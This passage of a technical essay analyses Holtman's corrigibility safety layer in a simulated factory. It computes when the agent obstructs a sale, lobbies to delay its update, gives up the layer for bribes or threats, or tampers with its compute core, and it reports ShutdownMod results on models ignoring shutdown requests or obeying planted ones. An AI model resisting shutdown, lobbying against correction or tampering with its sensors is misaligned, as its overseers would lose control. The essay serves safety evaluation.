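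Suppose people have sold the electric line while the agent still has R_PM, and the buyer will collect it at the end of this step. The agent can delay the collection by one step if it builds nine petrol cars instead of ten. It gives up 2 and avoids the next step's penalty, q, which is worth 0.9 × q today. The agent therefore gains from the delay if q is above about 2.2. The smallest penalty that made it service the line was 4.2, so every penalty large enough to make the agent service the line also makes it obstruct the sale. Blocking the sale for good would avoid penalties worth ten times as much, or 9 × q.

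The layer doesn't prevent this, because S2 covers only the signals from the terminal, and a lorry at the factory gate is part of the rest of the world. S1 even requires the obstruction, because an agent that held R_PM forever would also obstruct the sale.

There is some room between the two thresholds if maintenance takes few resources. When it takes only one petrol car, as in the 2019 simulation, a penalty from 0.42 to 2.2 would secure the maintenance without making a one-step delay worthwhile. People can widen this gap by making obstruction require more resources.

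Sending a payload without the penalty before collecting the line removes the agent's reason to keep the line, but only once the new payload takes effect. Until then, the agent plans as if R_PM will last forever, and it can still foresee the lorry. Suppose the new payload arrives after step 6 and the buyer comes at the end of step 7. At step 6, the agent counts a penalty from step 8 onwards. If one step of lobbying would delay the whole schedule by a step, it would save the agent 0.81 × q, or 3.4 at a penalty of 4.2, for a sacrifice of 2. So a well-known plan to sell the line could bring back lobbying over the terminal itself.

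A slightly different order avoids this:

1. People send a payload without the penalty for the electric line.
2. They offer the agent enough parts for one extra petrol car in return for the whole line.
3. The buyer collects the line only if the agent agrees.

An agent with the new payload accepts, because the line is worth nothing to it and the parts are worth 2. An agent with R_PM would refuse and keep the line. The agent therefore imagines no lorry in its future with R_PM, and it has no reason to delay the update, even if it knows the whole plan. This works only if people would leave the line alone after a refusal. Holtman's papers don't test either order, so an evaluator should simulate both before relying on the argument.

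Other penalties can set the agent against people in less obvious ways. Holtman considers a penalty on uncertainty about how many cars the factory will build. The penalty would discourage the agent from gambling, but it would also give the agent a reason to press the people around it to be more predictable in everything they do that affects the factory, except their use of the terminal. He warns that this pressure could become incompatible with human freedom or dignity, and people would then have to use the terminal to change the penalty.

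To find such motives, an evaluator can list everyone who might legitimately change the quantity a penalty measures. For the electric line, the list includes buyers, repair crews, safety inspectors and the fire brigade. The simulation should then give the agent a chance to hinder each of them.

### Lobbying that returns under other conditions

The layered agent never lobbies in the first factory model, but that model leaves out what people might do if an update seemed not to work. In Holtman's second model, people disable the petrol machinery if they see three more steps of petrol production after the update, and the agent can lobby to delay this as well.

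This attack happens only in the imagined future that the agent uses to compute the balancing term, because the real agent switches to electric cars immediately. The table compares what the agent does in that future with what it does in reality.

| Lobbying power | After the update, in the imagined future | Before the update, in reality |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Can't delay the attack | No lobbying |
| 0.2 | Lobbies once, shortly before the attack | No lobbying |
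| 0.3 | Lobbies in every step but the last | No lobbying |
| 0.4 to 0.8 | Lobbies in every step but the last | Lobbies to delay the update |
| 1 | Waits two steps, then lobbies in every step but the last | No lobbying |
| 2 | Waits two steps, then lobbies in about every second step | No lobbying |
| 5 | Waits two steps, then lobbies occasionally | No lobbying |

S1 explains the pattern. The agent acts like a permanent builder of petrol cars, which wants to delay the attack. Each step of lobbying means giving up one petrol car, and because of discounting, that loss matters less the later it comes, so the agent puts off lobbying as long as it can. A weak lobbyist gains so little from lobbying that it can do all it wants after the update. A strong lobbyist can also start after the update and still hold off the attack. In between, the agent wants to do more lobbying than it can fit in after the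 update, so it starts earlier, which delays the real update.

Holtman finds it encouraging that the problem disappears as the agent becomes more powerful. That is fair for this model, but he reports no values between 0.8 and 1, and the limits could move if the people reacted differently.

A flexibility penalty might lower the lobbying power above which lobbying is worthwhile for the agent. In the current model, R_PM should make little difference, because the attack spares the electric machinery. But if people instead cut the power to the whole factory, petrol production would fall from 20 to 0, and the agent would also incur the penalty, q, in every step. Ignoring discounting and the rounding of delays to whole steps, lobbying is then worthwhile if L × (20 + q) is more than 2, where L is the agent's lobbying power. Without a penalty, L must be above 0.1. With a penalty of 5, the limit is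 0.08, and with Holtman's 10,000 it is about 0.0002.

The range in which the agent delays the update could therefore extend much further down. The upper end would probably move little, because an agent with a lobbying power of 1 can hold off the attack indefinitely by lobbying after the update. Neither of Holtman's papers tests this combination, since his simulations of the flexibility penalty all leave out the attack. Running the second model with R_PM and a full power cut would be a useful next experiment.

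### Bribes and threats

An evaluator also needs to know what would make the agent give up the safety layer. In Holtman's two bribery simulations, the cat makes its offer just before step 3. The smallest bribe for which the agent would remove its correction function was between 4 and 6 petrol cars in the first simulation and between 5,004 and 5,006 in the second, where the agent had a penalty of 10,000 for changing its reward function. At a reward of 2 per car, the penalty equals 5,000 cars, so its only effect is to raise the required bribe by exactly that amount.

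Holtman ran both simulations without the flexibility penalty. With the penalty, an attacker could threaten the electric line and wouldn't need any cars to offer. A penalty of 5 per step adds up to 50 over an endless run. The layer alone is worth 8 to 12 to the agent (four to six cars), so the agent would give it up if it thought an attack on the line was more than about 20 per cent likely.

The extra penalty of 10,000 for changing the reward function would stop that, but not if the flexibility penalty were also 10,000. The agent incurs the first penalty once but the second at every step, which adds up to 100,000. It would then give up its layer in response to a threat it considered about 10 per cent likely to be carried out. The penalty for giving up the layer therefore has to exceed the discounted sum of the flexibility penalties.

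The agent's behaviour can change before an attack begins. In some of Holtman's runs, the agent foresaw that it would accept the cat's offer and prepared for it. At a lobbying power of 1.5, it spent both steps before the offer lobbying for an earlier button press, although it still had its correction function. An evaluator who started recording when the offer arrived would miss the lobbying. Holtman thinks designers could add a reward for raising the alarm when the agent expects to lose its reward function, but he leaves open how an agent can lose its safety properties gradually instead of all at once.

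The agent could also attack its own compute core and feed it false readings. Holtman proposes a five-metre zone around the core, with sensors that trigger a penalty if anything enters. He caps the production reward at twice the expected level and makes the penalty large enough to cancel everything the agent could gain under that cap. In the factory, the cap would be 40 per step, or 400 over an endless run.

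A flexibility penalty changes this calculation. An agent whose electric line had broken could gain by making the core register the line as working. It would avoid 50 in penalties at 5 per step, and 100,000 at 10,000 per step. People who add a flexibility penalty therefore have to recalculate the penalty that protects the core. Holtman warns against making this second penalty enormous, because an agent that devoted all its effort to defending its core might endanger people who never meant to go near it.

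He also suggests a decoy. Designers put a button inside the factory, surround it with the same sensors, and give the agent a high reward for pressing it without setting them off. Any press shuts the agent down. An agent that finds a way to fool the sensors will use it on the button first, where the only damage is a lost day of production.

### From the model to the factory

Everything so far assumes that the agent predicts its world correctly. A learning agent can satisfy S2 from the start, but S2 describes the agent's decisions inside its own model, which may be wrong about the factory.

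Holtman illustrates this with a robot covered in pink polka dots. The agent paints the robot, drives it into the building that houses the core, and tampers with the core to raise the recorded number of cars. The sensors would detect the robot, but the agent has never seen their readings for a robot with polka dots, and it wrongly predicts a 0.027 per cent chance of a penalty in each step. The tampering corrupts the software, S2 stops holding, and the factory explodes. Holtman considers this chain of errors very unlikely, and says engineers could estimate the risk in simulations, because detecting a large object in a room is a simple problem. He expects it to be harder to estimate the risk of a mistake in ordinary production, such as a faster process that slowly runs out of control. Engineers can simulate that too, but they would have the kind of difficulty bridge designers have in predicting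 when wind and traffic will make a bridge oscillate dangerously.

The flexibility penalty depends on predictions in the same way. If the agent wrongly predicts that it could rebuild the electric line in two steps, V[R_E] stays high and the agent gives up the line without expecting a penalty. The proof still holds, but the ability is gone. An evaluator can compare the agent's estimate with a real trial, in which people send R_E for a few steps and count the cars.

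Spare parts are another way the factory can differ from the model. S2 doesn't protect the terminal's hardware, and a flexibility penalty can make its components more valuable to the agent. If the electric line needed a relay that the agent could find only in the terminal, the relay would be worth up to 50 to an agent with a penalty of 5 per step, and taking it would disconnect the people. Keeping spare relays in stock would remove most of this motive, and a safety zone around the terminal would add some protection. This can be tested in simulation by breaking the line, leaving the terminal as the only source of parts, and seeing what the agent does.

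Holtman and Alexander Turner, who led the work on POWER, argued online about how far a proof about a model applies to a real agent. Turner had read the abstract and about six pages of the 2019 paper. He objected that the abstract's promise of a safety layer for arbitrarily advanced agents sounded like a claim about how such agents would behave once deployed. He thought the paper used "corrigible" for an agent that satisfies a formal property, and that this property might match corrigible behaviour only in certain situations. In his own work, he avoids this problem by writing "POWER" for the quantity in the theorem and "power" for the everyday idea.

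Turner's more technical objection was that the proof assumes designers can point to the event "button pressed" inside the agent's model of the world. He argued that nobody knows how to do this reliably for an advanced agent. A signal that is either 0 or 1 can't distinguish a world in which people press the button from one in which a rock falls on it. He thought that corrigibility requires removing the agent's incentives to interfere with the button, but that removing them isn't enough.

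Holtman replied that the paper states its properties and conditions openly, and that using a word for a formal definition is normal in mathematics. He agreed that Turner's description of the result was broadly correct, and asked why anyone would expect more from such a paper. He offered a lower risk, and said nobody could offer zero risk. He wanted the agent to stop no matter what pressed the button, even a rock, because he didn't trust a learned system to tell people from rocks in every emergency and would rather accept an occasional needless stop.

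Holtman also argued that engineers can test an agent under the conditions in which it will work, and then keep those conditions from changing. For example, they would keep a factory agent inside the factory and keep radically new technology out. Turner doubted that this would work for AGI, because people might not survive the test and because nobody can keep the world from changing.

Holtman and Turner largely agree on what Holtman proved. Holtman's answer about the rock is convincing for a stop button, where a false alarm does little harm, but less so for an input terminal, where a false signal could replace the agent's goal. Turner's point applies even more strongly to compensations, because the penalty works only if the agent's model correctly judges whether the whole factory is "able to build electric cars", whereas a button press is a single event. People who report that a guarantee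 survived should therefore name the exact property, list the conditions of the proof, and give separate evidence that the real factory meets them.

### Measuring filters and guards

Evaluators of action filters and language-model guards have to measure both violations and usefulness, before and after the compensation, on the same version of the system and under the same disturbances. Leaving out any part can hide a failure.

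The cart example shows why the disturbances matter. After tests on a dry floor, its designers narrowed the over-cautious filter's margin, and the cart made its trip faster while still stopping in time on that floor. On a wet floor, the new filter lets the cart hit the wall, whereas the old one would have stopped it in time. Testing only on a dry floor would miss that the designers made the cart faster by giving up part of the guarantee.

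A count of zero violations also means little without the number of trials. A filter that fails in 1 per cent of runs still has about a 5 per cent chance of showing no failures in 300 runs. If a developer updates the language model between the two measurements, nobody can tell whether the new guard or the new model caused the difference.

### Testing shutdown in language-model agents

After a change to a language-model agent, the property to check is often whether it stops when an authorised person tells it to. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to turn any recorded agent run into a test of this. The tester cuts the record off at some point, inserts a request to shut down, and asks a model for the next response. The model may stop, postpone, refuse, or ask a controller to check whether the request carries the operator's signature.

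The tests covered seven models on 50 tasks from each of three sources: software bugs, command-line tasks and recorded conversations with real developers. Each model received six kinds of request at ten points in each task, for a total of 63,000 tests. Even with the signature check available, the models failed to comply in 0.8 per cent of tests on the bugs, 3.6 per cent on the command-line tasks and 1.4 per cent on the conversations. In the conversations, 60.8 per cent of the failures came after the controller had confirmed that the request was genuine.

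Biyani and colleagues also ran tests without the signature check. In some, they planted shutdown requests in files and query results that the agent read while working. In these tests, the agent is wrong to stop. The table gives the results for the command-line tasks.

| Model | Ignored a genuine request, with signature check | Ignored a genuine request, without it | Obeyed a planted request, without it |
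|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Without the signature check, Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for far more genuine requests than Fable 5 did. But it also stopped for most of the planted requests, so anyone who could slip a sentence into a file could halt its work. An evaluator who tested only genuine requests would miss that weakness. Fable 5 ignored nearly all the planted requests and many of the genuine ones. For most models, the check greatly reduced the share of genuine requests they ignored. The runs with the check aren't fully comparable to those without it, because they covered ten points in each task instead of one and reminded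 the model that it could verify the request. An evaluator would have to run the planted requests with the check in place to find out whether it also prevents unwanted stops.

Testing at only one point in a task can mislead. On the command-line tasks, Qwen ignored 21.6 per cent of requests near the start and 2.9 per cent near the end, mostly because it treated them with less suspicion later on. On the software bugs, DeepSeek's rate rose from 1.6 to 6.1 per cent during a task. Kimi sometimes treated a warning about its budget as a reason to finish quickly. Counting refusals is also not enough, because on both kinds of benchmark task, most models that didn't comply issued the next command instead of refusing.

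Models may behave better when they recognise a test, so Biyani and colleagues asked two other models to estimate the probability that each transcript came from an evaluation. The average estimate was 0.95 for the software bugs and 0.98 for the command-line tasks, but 0.79 for the developer conversations, close to the 0.81 that the same judges gave transcripts from real use. Developers could therefore check a modified guard by replaying their own users' recent sessions.

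The method measures whether a model stops once a request arrives, so it can't detect an agent that keeps people from making the request. The agent in Holtman's second factory, which lobbies to delay the update and then accepts it at once, would get a perfect score. Biyani and colleagues suggest putting the shutdown mechanism inside the task environment, where an agent could tamper with it.
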